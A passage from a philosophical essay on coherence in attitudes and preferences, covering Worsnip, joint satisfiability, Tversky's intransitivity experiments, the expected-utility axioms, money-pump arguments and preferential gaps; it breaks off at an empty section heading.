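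### Davidson on interpreting other people

The combinations that philosophers call incoherent, such as Ruth's circle of preferences, are harder to defend, and some philosophers doubt that a mind can contain them. The most influential source of this doubt is the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can attribute attitudes to people only if we assume that those attitudes largely fit together.

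Worsnip gives the example of Tim, who intends to drink a beer and walks to the fridge. We conclude that Tim thinks there is beer in the fridge, though his walk alone doesn't establish this. He could instead think that the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage, if his intentions had nothing to do with his beliefs. We dismiss that interpretation because it makes no sense of what he does. Every action fits countless combinations of beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who didn't presume coherence could never choose among them.

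Davidson applied this reasoning to preferences in *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974). He doubted that we can clearly say what would convince us that a man preferred A to B, B to C and C to A all at the same time. If the man made those choices over an afternoon, we could always suspect that his tastes had changed or that he had misunderstood an option. Davidson compared the transitivity of preference to that of "longer than". We assume that if one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. Nobody discovered this by measuring sticks, because we wouldn't be measuring length unless we already assumed it.

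This argument supports a presumption about a person's attitudes as a whole, so it allows isolated failures. Davidson himself tried to explain irrationality by supposing that parts of a mind can be partly separate. Many readers took him to make the much stronger claim that an interpreter must also see people as believing the truth and pursuing the good. Worsnip doubts that Davidson meant this and thinks it would be a mistake. We can work out what Tim believes about the fridge even if he ought to be at a child support hearing instead of drinking. If that is right, the need to interpret people limits how disorganised their aims can be much more than how bad they can be.

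### Worsnip's test for incoherence

Worsnip makes Davidson's idea more precise. He defines a set of attitudes as incoherent if and only if having those attitudes partly consists in being disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one of them. The set can include the absence of an attitude, such as not intending the means to one's end.

Full transparency rules out both self-deception and fragmentation, in which a person holds two attitudes but never considers them together. It doesn't require the person to realise that the combination breaks any rule. The definition describes what would happen to incoherent attitudes if the person became fully aware of them. People very often lack that awareness, and they can still have incoherent attitudes without it.

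The phrase "part of what it is to have those attitudes" excludes personal quirks. Fink, in *What (in)coherence is not*, gives the example of someone who fears becoming obese and would give up either her intention to eat sugar or her intention to eat butter if she noticed she had both. Her two intentions aren't incoherent, because she would give one up out of fear and not because of the nature of intention.

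In Worsnip's example of incoherent preferences, a philosopher could spend his Saturday working on an article, volunteering at a homeless shelter, or rewatching *Friday Night Lights*. The article seems important enough to justify not volunteering, and he can write it in his pyjamas, so he prefers writing to volunteering. It seems callous to watch television instead of helping the homeless, so he prefers volunteering to television. But writing is hard after a long week and nobody is morally required to do it, so he prefers television to writing.

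The philosopher can have all three preferences at once, in the way that people have preferences while they are asleep. They persist because he compares only two options at a time. On Worsnip's account, he will probably compare writing with volunteering and reject volunteering, then compare writing with television and choose television. He never compares television with volunteering, which would have shown him that his preferences conflict.

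If the philosopher had all three options vividly in mind and calmly announced all three preferences, we would think he was joking. Worsnip thinks the philosopher would feel pressure to revise one of them. If he felt none, on Worsnip's view they would be only pro tanto desires, not preferences. The same applies to other attitudes. A "belief" that someone sincerely maintains while admitting that all the evidence is against it may really be a hope, and an "intention" that someone keeps while consciously refusing to take the necessary means may really be a wish.

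This looks like it could explain away any counterexample. Suppose a philosopher who believes that some contradictions are true reports, after years of reflection, that she believes both a claim and its negation. Worsnip has to say either that she is wrong about her own beliefs or that they are not incoherent. He replies that any theory of belief will imply that some people misdescribe their beliefs, so this can't be an objection to his in particular. He adds that readers who find her state of mind intelligible will probably also doubt that it is incoherent. The reply is fair, but Worsnip himself says that claims of this kind are not empirical predictions, so no experiment could show that someone has knowingly maintained a cycle of preferences.

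Weakness of will is a more serious difficulty. Many people can admit that they ought to give away most of what they earn and that they don't intend to. Philosophers commonly count this as incoherent, yet people seem able to remain in this state under full transparency. Worsnip answers that incoherence comes in degrees. Someone who judges that she ought to give has some disposition to intend to give, but it is weak enough that other things can block it. The disposition against intending an end without intending the means is much stronger. The gap between what people say they value and what they intend to do is probably the most familiar kind of incoherence, and on Worsnip's account it is one of the mildest.

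### Coherence as joint satisfiability

Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, accept that Worsnip has found a reliable symptom of incoherence, but deny that he has explained what incoherence is. They point out that a person who notices that two of her beliefs are contradictory sees that something is wrong and reasons about which to give up, rather than simply finding that one has vanished. The natural explanation of her disposition to revise is that she has noticed the incoherence. But if incoherence explains the disposition, it is circular to explain incoherence by the disposition.

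Worsnip had already answered a related objection someone might raise, that he defines coherence by attitudes and attitudes by coherence. He replied that we can describe the dispositions, such as a tendency to drop one of two beliefs, without using the word "coherence". That avoids a circular definition, but Fullhart and Martinez are asking why people have these dispositions. In a later book, *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Worsnip presents the account as a test for incoherence, which the circularity objection doesn't undermine, and takes no position on whether it is also an analysis.

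Fullhart and Martinez's own account resembles Marcus's test, with attitudes in place of rules. They start from the idea that attitudes have conditions of satisfaction. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the person carries it out. They then take a psychological profile, a partial description of someone's attitudes at one time, which may include the absence of an attitude. The profile is coherent if and only if there is a logically possible world that meets two conditions:

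1. every attitude in the profile is satisfied in that world;
2. the profile is still a correct description of the person's mind in that world.

Contradictory beliefs fail the first condition because no possible world makes both true. The second condition covers missing attitudes. Suppose a man intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes he won't manage it unless he now intends to get ordained, but he has no such intention. There are possible worlds in which he officiates and his belief is true, but in all of them he intends to get ordained, so the profile, which lacks that intention, doesn't describe him correctly there.

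To apply the account to the philosopher's Saturday, Fullhart and Martinez need to know what satisfies a preference. They suggest that preferring one thing to another involves judging it better, all things considered. On this view, the philosopher judges writing better than volunteering, volunteering better than television, and television better than writing. If no two options are equally good or too close to rank, they can be ordered in six ways.

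| Order, best first | Judgements that are false |
|---|---|
| Writing, volunteering, television | Television is better than writing |
| Writing, television, volunteering | Volunteering is better than television; television is better than writing |
| Volunteering, writing, television | Writing is better than volunteering; television is better than writing |
| Volunteering, television, writing | Writing is better than volunteering |
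| Television, writing, volunteering | Volunteering is better than television |
| Television, volunteering, writing | Writing is better than volunteering; volunteering is better than television |

Every ranking of the options makes at least one of the judgements false. This includes rankings with ties, because if two options are equally good, the judgement that one is better than the other is false. So no world satisfies all three preferences, and the profile fails the first condition.

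The proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that "better than" is transitive, since the table lists only transitive orders. A few philosophers deny this, and on their view the three judgements might all be true. The second is that a preference contains a judgement. Hume would have rejected this, since he thought that passions represent nothing and so cannot be false. If a preference for writing over volunteering is merely a tendency to choose writing when those are the two options, and choosing it is enough to satisfy the preference, then the philosopher could satisfy all three of his preferences. He could face the three choices on three different Saturdays and choose the option he prefers each time. A moderate Humean who wants to condemn the cycle needs another argument, such as that it exposes the philosopher to a money pump, a series of trades that he would accept one by one but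 that would leave him worse off by his own standards.

Conflicting desires also pose a problem for the account. If a guest at a party wants both to stay and to leave, no possible world satisfies both desires, so the account seems to make an ordinary state of mind incoherent. Fullhart and Martinez reply that his desires are probably instrumental. He wants to leave because he thinks it will help him be rested, and he wants to stay because he thinks it will help him have fun. In some possible world, perhaps one where he can sleep late the next day, he gets both rest and fun, and his beliefs about how to get them are true.

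They are stricter about non-instrumental desires. Someone who wants sleep more than fun and also fun more than sleep does seem confused. But they also say that someone who wants to do something for its own sake and believes she won't do it is incoherent, because the world cannot fit both the desire and the belief. This is hard to believe, since a woman who wants to talk to her dead brother again and knows she never will is unhappy but hardly incoherent.

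Fullhart and Martinez avoid this result by counting a desire as satisfied if its object is desirable, whether or not the person gets it. The bereaved woman's attitudes are then jointly satisfied, because talking to her brother would be good and she won't do it. The guest's desires are also coherent, since staying can be desirable in one respect and leaving in another. This is close to Feldman and Hazlett's view of the woman who is unsure about having a child. Fullhart and Martinez's account gives better verdicts, but they acknowledge that it is an anti-Humean theory of desire. It therefore works best if what is good determines whether both preferences and desires are correct.

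Weakness of will also causes trouble for Fullhart and Martinez. A man can believe truly that he ought to apologise and still not intend to, so there is a world that satisfies this profile. They are inclined to conclude that weakness of will isn't incoherent, though they allow that it might be if judging that one ought to act already involves intending to act. If they are right, a person could knowingly neglect everything she thinks she ought to do and still be coherent.

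Both accounts treat attitudes as coherent whenever they don't clash. In *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, Fogal objects that this ignores the difference between attitudes that support one another and attitudes that are unrelated. In his example, one person believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he himself can fly. Another believes that Superman can fly and that Superman loves pasta, and doesn't care about Superman. Neither has clashing beliefs, but only the first person's beliefs fit together. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) develop this point into a theory that explains coherence by how attitudes support one another.

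Values can be free of conflict without supporting one another. Someone who cares about chess, wet weather and the honour of her regiment has no conflict to resolve, but it would be odd to praise her values for fitting together well. Worsnip's *Coherence* allows for a notion of coherence that depends on support between the contents of attitudes. It distinguishes this from the formal notion in debates about structural rationality, on which we can detect a clash from the pattern of the attitudes alone. The formal notion is the relevant one for asking which value systems coherence excludes. If coherence also required positive support, it would count against people with scattered interests, though it is hard to see what they would be doing wrong.

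### Attitudes nobody can be aware of having

Fink's main objection to Worsnip is that some combinations of attitudes can't be held under full transparency by anyone. Suppose a woman intends to fix her car but has no belief about whether she intends to. She can't become fully aware of this combination, because becoming aware of her intention gives her the belief she lacked. We therefore can't ask whether she would keep this combination under full transparency. Fink adds that if the test is an ordinary conditional with an impossible "if" clause, standard logic makes it automatically true, so the woman counts as incoherent for no reason.

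Worsnip might reply that a combination is coherent if nobody can be aware of it. Fink thinks this would count some real failures as coherent. For example, a man might believe that it is raining, and believe that if he believes it is raining, then he believes that he believes it, yet not believe that he believes it. He seems to fail to draw an obvious conclusion from his own beliefs, but he could never be aware of the whole combination.

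The other repair is to weaken awareness so that it doesn't involve belief. The woman could then be aware that she intends to fix her car and also aware that she doesn't believe she intends to. That would be so peculiar that she would surely revise something. The test would therefore count her as incoherent merely for lacking a belief about her own intention. If she formed that belief, she would need another belief about it, and so on without end. As Fink remarks, no living agent could realistically be coherent by this standard.

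Joint satisfiability classifies both cases correctly. There is a possible world in which the woman fixes her car and has no belief about her intention, so her profile is coherent. No possible world fits the man's profile, because his second belief is true only if he believes that he believes it is raining, and his profile excludes that belief. So Fink's objection is a reason to prefer Fullhart and Martinez's account as a definition. It is a much weaker objection to using Worsnip's account as a rule of thumb, because conflicts of value seldom depend on what people believe about their own beliefs.

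### Can anyone violate a requirement of coherence?

Lee (2020) argues in *The Real Myth of Coherence* that nobody ever violates a requirement of coherence on beliefs and intentions. The argument depends on distinguishing attitudes that a person is currently using in thought or action from those she merely has stored. Lee agrees with Worsnip that flatly incoherent self-reports are unintelligible, and concludes that the beliefs and intentions someone is using at one time always cohere. Stored attitudes can conflict, but Lee denies that the requirements apply to them.

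In one of Lee's examples, a person decides at midnight to make an omelette for breakfast, knowing that she will have to crack some eggs. In the morning she realizes she is about to miss a conference deadline, works until noon without thinking of breakfast, and never forms the intention to crack any eggs. Her stored attitudes break the rule that a person should intend the means she believes necessary to her ends, but it would be harsh to call her irrational. Lee compares her to a tenant who is listening to music through headphones and fails to hear a child screaming in the lake outside. The tenant is able to hear and has a duty to notice, but nobody could fairly blame him.

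Lee assumes that irrationality always makes a person open to blame-like criticism. Stored attitudes can conflict without making anyone open to such criticism, so no requirement of rationality can forbid the conflict. The requirements therefore apply only to attitudes in use. Since those attitudes never violate them, the requirements are descriptions of how beliefs and intentions work rather than rules.

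Lee's conclusion depends largely on whether irrationality and blame are so closely connected. An exhausted accountant who adds a column wrongly has made a mistake even if no one could have expected better of her. If incoherence is a failing of that sort, then the person who forgot her omelette was incoherent, though blameless. Lee recognises that some philosophers hold rationality to an idealised standard of this kind and does not try to refute them, so the conclusion holds only for those who share Lee's notion of irrationality. Even if they are right, a person whose beliefs and intentions cohere can still be criticised for believing or intending things that she has no good reason to.

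Lee's argument covers beliefs and intentions, but not preferences. If it extended to preferences, the philosopher would break no requirement on Saturday, because whenever he compared two options, at least one of his three preferences would be dormant.

### Intransitive choices in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to find out whether people have cyclical preferences. This is hard because people who face the same choice repeatedly don't always choose the same way. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) therefore counted one option as preferred to another if a person chose it more than half the time. Transitivity then requires that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C also usually chooses A over C.

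Tversky suspected that a sensible rule of thumb could lead people to break this requirement. He imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer ignores the difference and hires the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 122 and 124 and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the scores are close and experience decides. But the third beats the first by four points, so the employer prefers the third to the first.

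Tversky used five gambles to produce the same pattern with money. The expected value in the table is the average amount a gamble would pay over many plays.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose e. He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky mixed in other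 gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

Six of the eight violated transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Because Tversky had selected people who seemed likely to behave like this, we can infer little from the result about how common such choices are. The pattern also depended on the details of the gambles. When he gave three sets of gambles to another 36 students, 13 met his criterion for the original set, but only six did for the set with larger differences in chance, and eight for the set with smaller differences in prize.

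Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that such data do not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She always picks the one closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her ranking of the places changes from day to day. Out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. By Tversky's criterion her preferences form a cycle, even though her ranking is transitive every day.

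Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different hypothesis, that on each occasion a person chooses according to some transitive ranking, which may change between occasions. This still limits the person's choices. Any transitive ranking without ties that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. So the rate at which the person chooses C over A cannot exceed the rate at which she chooses B over A plus the rate at which she chooses C over B. The adviser's rates are two thirds, one third and one third, which is exactly at the limit. Another adviser in the example chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent. He passes Tversky's criterion, but he chooses C over A 30 per cent of the time when the limit is 20, so no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices.

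The same arithmetic applies to Tversky's participant. He chose c over a 30 per cent of the time and e over c 40 per cent of the time, so the limit for e over a is 70 per cent. He chose e over a 85 per cent of the time, but with only 20 choices for each pair, the 15-point excess could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data together with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations of the limits only about as often as their test would produce by chance, roughly 5 per cent of the time.

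Early replications supported Tversky's conclusion that preferences can be systematically intransitive, but more recent research has questioned the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that his conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders. *Risky decision making* (2016) also describes the earlier evidence as not decisive.

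The reanalysis doesn't prove that everyone's preferences are transitive. A second professor could have a fixed cycle among the three meeting places but pick the wrong one a third of the time through carelessness, and her choices would show the same proportions as the adviser's. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to look at whole sequences of choices and see whether the same cycle recurs within a short time.

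Tversky's interviews are more direct evidence of what happens in a person's mind. One participant said he took the higher prize when the chances were nearly equal and the better chance when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might lead to intransitive choices, the participant said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. After Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they said they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. Worsnip's account would lead us to expect this, because people who compare two gambles at a time can make choices that form a cycle without noticing. A harder test would be to show participants their own cycles and ask whether they stood by every choice.

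## Which value systems do the axioms of rational preference rule out?

Decision theorists commonly require rational preferences to satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Moderate Humeans usually take their constraints from this list, so if coherence excludes any value systems, we should be able to use these axioms to identify them.

### The four axioms

The axioms apply to preferences among lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a certain outcome is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. In the table, X, Y and Z are any lotteries, and a mixture of X and Z is a lottery that yields X with a probability between 0 and 1, exclusive, and otherwise yields Z.

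| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then she likes X at least as much as Z. |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she prefers any mixture of X and Z to the mixture that gives Y the same chance in place of X. |
| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. |

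Independence excludes a common way of caring about certainty. Suppose a man prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Each gamble in the second pair is equivalent to a 25 per cent chance of getting the option with the same prize in the first pair and a 75 per cent chance of nothing, so independence requires him to rank both pairs the same way.

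Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose Alice, the house buyer who puts cost before everything else, can choose between a guaranteed affordable house in a dull area and a gamble. The gamble will almost certainly get her an affordable house in a lovely area, but it might leave her with one over budget. If she refuses the gamble however small the risk, she violates continuity, which requires that some risk be small enough to accept. Many people think they have an absolute priority, such as never risking a child's life for money, but most of them accept a small risk to children's lives for convenience when they drive them to the shops.

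In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what follows from axioms of this kind. An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o).

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and each sum runs over all outcomes. In other words, she ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average utility. Suppose Ruth gives utility 10 to keeping her friend's secret without offending her colleague, 6 to keeping it but snubbing the colleague, and 0 to letting it out. She is then indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

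The numbers describe how Ruth ranks gambles. They needn't measure her happiness, and she needn't calculate anything. The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, a claim that needs a separate argument.

### The dean's three contracts

The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the first example, from 1955. A dean has offered a job to a candidate, here called Nadia, and has three contracts ready: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Nadia prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gains prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. She starts with contract A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

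| Exchange | Nadia gives up | Nadia receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

This version fails if Nadia knows in advance that the dean will offer the three exchanges and stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards from the end. She would accept the third exchange if she reached it, so accepting the second would leave her with A after paying $60. She would rather keep C after paying $20, so she will refuse the second. Accepting the first exchange therefore gets her C for $20, which she prefers to A, so nobody has exploited her.

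*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents a money pump that works on people who think ahead. With the dean's contracts, it works as follows.

| Offer | If Nadia accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays $20, keeps A and gets no more offers | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She exchanges A for B at no charge | The dean makes offer 3 |
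| 3 | She exchanges A for C at no charge | She keeps A at no charge |

Nadia can keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But she knows that she would accept offer 3, since she prefers C to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between getting B and paying $20 to keep A, so she pays if she prefers A to B by more than $20. If her preferences would stay cyclic after small changes in her wealth, a longer series of offers can cost her over a million dollars.

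An earlier pump with foresight had a weakness that this one avoids. It required the agent to trust her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by doing something irrational, and someone who has just acted irrationally may have little ground for such trust. Here Nadia's rational choice ends the game at once, and the argument needs her to be rational only where she has made no mistake yet:

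1. Suppose she could reach offer 3 without an irrational choice. She would then have been rational at offer 2, and would have foreseen taking C at offer 3. But she prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 was irrational, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose she could reach offer 2 without an irrational choice. By step 1, she would have to accept B there. She would have foreseen this at offer 1, where she prefers A with $20 less to B. Refusing offer 1 was therefore irrational, which is again a contradiction.
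3. So refusing offer 1 is irrational, and she has to pay.

The same kind of money pump works against the man who violates independence. He holds a ticket that gives him a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second round, where he will have an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The seller announces that anyone who reaches the second round may exchange that chance for a certain $3,000. The man knows he would accept, so his ticket now amounts to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. He prefers the original 20 per cent chance of $4,000, so he pays the seller a dollar to withdraw the offer. He could have kept that chance for free by declining the offer in the second round.

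Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. He finds only a near money pump against violations of continuity, so the case against people like Alice is weaker than the case against Nadia.

### Refusing to trade

Nadia might say that she never pays to exchange one contract for another. Gustafsson replies that if she prefers A to B, she must prefer it by some margin, so she must be willing to pay something, perhaps a tiny amount, to exchange B for A. If her preferences are too coarse for small payments to matter, the dean can instead require her to accept a small chance of a noticeable loss.

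She could also point out that such deans are rare. Gustafsson denies that this matters, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. If her preferences would force her to act irrationally in some possible situation, something is already wrong with them. Changing her preferences when the dean appears doesn't help her either, since the argument already implies that she would have to give up the cycle to escape the pump.

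Arif Ahmed proposes a subtler defence, called self-regulation, in which Nadia avoids, where she can, any option that might lead to a result she wouldn't choose from the full menu. She would never pick "A with $20 less" from a menu that included A, so she refuses offer 1. Gustafsson answers that her refusal is still irrational by the three-step argument above. He also constructs a money pump that self-regulation doesn't block.

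Adapted to the contracts, the argument begins with a fair lottery that gives Nadia A, B or C with equal chances. After the draw, the dean will offer, for $40, to exchange the contract she has won for the one she prefers to it. If she wins A he will offer C, if she wins B he will offer A, and if she wins C he will offer B. She would accept in each case. So before the draw, she has an equal chance of ending up with each contract and is certain to pay $40. The dean offers to call off the later exchange for $20 now, and she accepts. Refusing every offer would have given her the same chances for free. Self-regulation doesn't help her, because each result she can now expect is one she would have rejected from the full menu.

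Distinguishing A from "A when I could have had B" also removes Nadia's cycle. Whether such redescriptions are legitimate depends on what counts as an object of preference.

The remaining defence relies on memory. When Nadia considers an exchange, she might recall what she has already turned down and refuse to end up with anything worse, or she might make a plan at the start and stick to it. Philosophers call people who stick to their plans resolute. Gustafsson replies with a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those she could have had earlier.

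The reply has some force in Nadia's case, because resoluteness would require her to act against her present preferences. At offer 3 she would have to keep A even though she prefers C and could get C for free. The reply has much less force against someone whose preferences have gaps.

### Ties that are not strict cycles

Even if the money pump argument works, it doesn't establish all of transitivity. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) points out that the classic version applies only to cycles of strict preference. A climber may be indifferent between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres) and Monte Rosa (4,633), and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso (4,061), because those differences in height are too small to matter to him. If he still prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso, his preferences violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle.

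In 2010 Gustafsson proposed turning such preferences into a cycle by means of bets on three events.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| Bet 2 | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
| Bet 3 | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

Bet 2 is better than bet 1 if event 3 occurs, and the climber is indifferent between them otherwise, so he should prefer bet 2. By the same reasoning, he should prefer bet 3 to bet 2 and bet 1 to bet 3, which completes a strict cycle. Mongin objects that the climber's preferences may depend on the events. If the events are that he will be in excellent, mediocre or fair condition next year, he may find all three climbs equally dull in excellent condition and equally horrendous in mediocre condition. He then prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only in fair condition, so the cycle doesn't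 arise.

Gustafsson's later book also uses an approach that needs no events. It assumes that if someone is indifferent between two options, making either slightly worse breaks the tie. Suppose that the climber would still prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso if Mont Blanc cost him $2. He prefers Gran Paradiso to Monte Rosa with a $1 fee, since the fee breaks that tie, and he prefers Monte Rosa with a $1 fee to Mont Blanc with a $2 fee. These strict preferences form a cycle. But the approach works only if the climber was truly indifferent. If he merely lacked a preference, a dollar might make no difference, so Gustafsson's defence of transitivity relies on completeness.

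### Gaps in preference

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, in which case she has a preferential gap.

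The natural money pump for gaps has two steps. The owner of the egg can trade it for the album, and then trade the album and a dollar for the egg. She has no preference at either step, so she might accept both trades and lose a dollar for nothing. But unlike Nadia's preferences, hers never require her to accept.

Thornley proposes a policy that removes even this risk. An agent following the policy never chooses an option after turning down one that it prefers. Once the woman has given up the egg, she will not accept the egg with a dollar less. She does not prefer that option to the album, so the policy does not require her to act against her preferences.

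Thornley also proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy would require her to act against a preference if it forbade B and she preferred B to C. But it forbids B only if she prefers A to B, and by transitivity she would then prefer A to C as well. With foresight, she would have kept A because she preferred it to both remaining options.

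Gustafsson denies that this saves her. His argument in the book aims to show that she should never have given up the egg:

1. Ending up with the egg minus a dollar, when she could have kept the egg for free, is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If her beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice.
3. The final exchange can't be the irrational one, because by then she can no longer keep the egg for free, and she doesn't prefer the album to what she gets.
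4. So the irrational choice was giving up the egg.
5. Whether that choice was irrational can't depend on what she in fact does later. It was therefore irrational even if she goes on to keep the album.

Gustafsson then uses this result in a money pump against gaps. The odd conclusion is that a woman who has no preference between the album and the egg, and is certain that she would keep the album, acts irrationally by accepting it merely because someone will later make her a bad offer that she will decline. Gustafsson recognizes that a defender of gaps could avoid this conclusion by denying step 3 and saying that it would be irrational for the woman to depart from the rule she uses to settle such choices. This amounts to rejecting Decision-Tree Separability.

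In online comments on the policy, Gustafsson makes the same point. When the woman is holding the album, the egg with a dollar less is no worse than anything she can still get, so she has no reason to rule it out. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps isn't enough reason to adopt the policy, since she could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

The reply seems to set too high a standard for a rule that settles choices preference leaves open. If the woman tossed a coin between the album and the cheaper egg, the result would give her no reason to choose either, but few people would call her irrational for following it. Her memory can settle the choice in the same way. Gustafsson is right that the policy doesn't explain why accepting the cheaper egg would be irrational, but to show that gaps need not lead to loss, it is enough that she can rationally decline it.

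*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also agrees with Thornley, and cites work by Petersen that turns the policy into a formal rule. It argues that the example counts against Separability, and therefore against the attempt to derive the axioms from money pumps. It adds that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that she could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. Nadia's preferences fail this weaker test because they have no gaps to fill and are already cyclic.

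Thornley's larger claim is that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a needless loss. Thornley was writing about a common argument that any sufficiently advanced artificial agent would avoid such losses and would therefore maximise expected utility, but the claim about the theorems holds for agents of any kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. The "Dutch book" theorems are, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies for acting on observations, does deal with inferior policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

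One commenter on Thornley's essay offered a theorem as a counterexample. If an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs her money in total, then her preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it excludes only cycles. The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch already assumes completeness.

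Some arguments against gaps don't involve exploitation. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears consider two lives, a and b. Neither is better than the other, and they aren't equally good. A third life, a⁺, is slightly better than a but not comparable with b. A coin toss decides which lives two people will have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | One person gets a, the other b | They get the same two lives the other way round |
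| Lottery 2 | Both get a⁺ | Both get b |

No possible result of lottery 2 is better than any possible result of lottery 1, because the results are not comparable, which suggests that lottery 2 isn't better. But each person has an even chance of a or b in lottery 1 and of a⁺ or b in lottery 2, so lottery 2 gives both a better prospect. Anyone who believes in gaps has to reject one of these arguments. It may be easiest to reject the first and accept that a lottery can be better without having a better possible result. Both arguments are about which lives are better, and they bear on preferences only if people ought to prefer what is better.

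### Counting the patterns that transitivity excludes

Counting the possible patterns of preference shows how much transitivity rules out. Suppose an agent compares every pair in a set of n options and is never indifferent. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each comparison can go either way, so there are 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns. A transitive pattern is a ranking of the options from best to worst, and there are n! such rankings (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

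| Options | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three options, transitivity rules out only Nadia's cycle and its reverse, but with ten it rules out almost every pattern of preferences. An agent who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so she has very little freedom in how she combines a large number of preferences. The share of patterns ruled out doesn't measure how likely real people are to be intransitive, because nobody forms preferences by tossing a coin for each pair.

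### Why any outcome can come first

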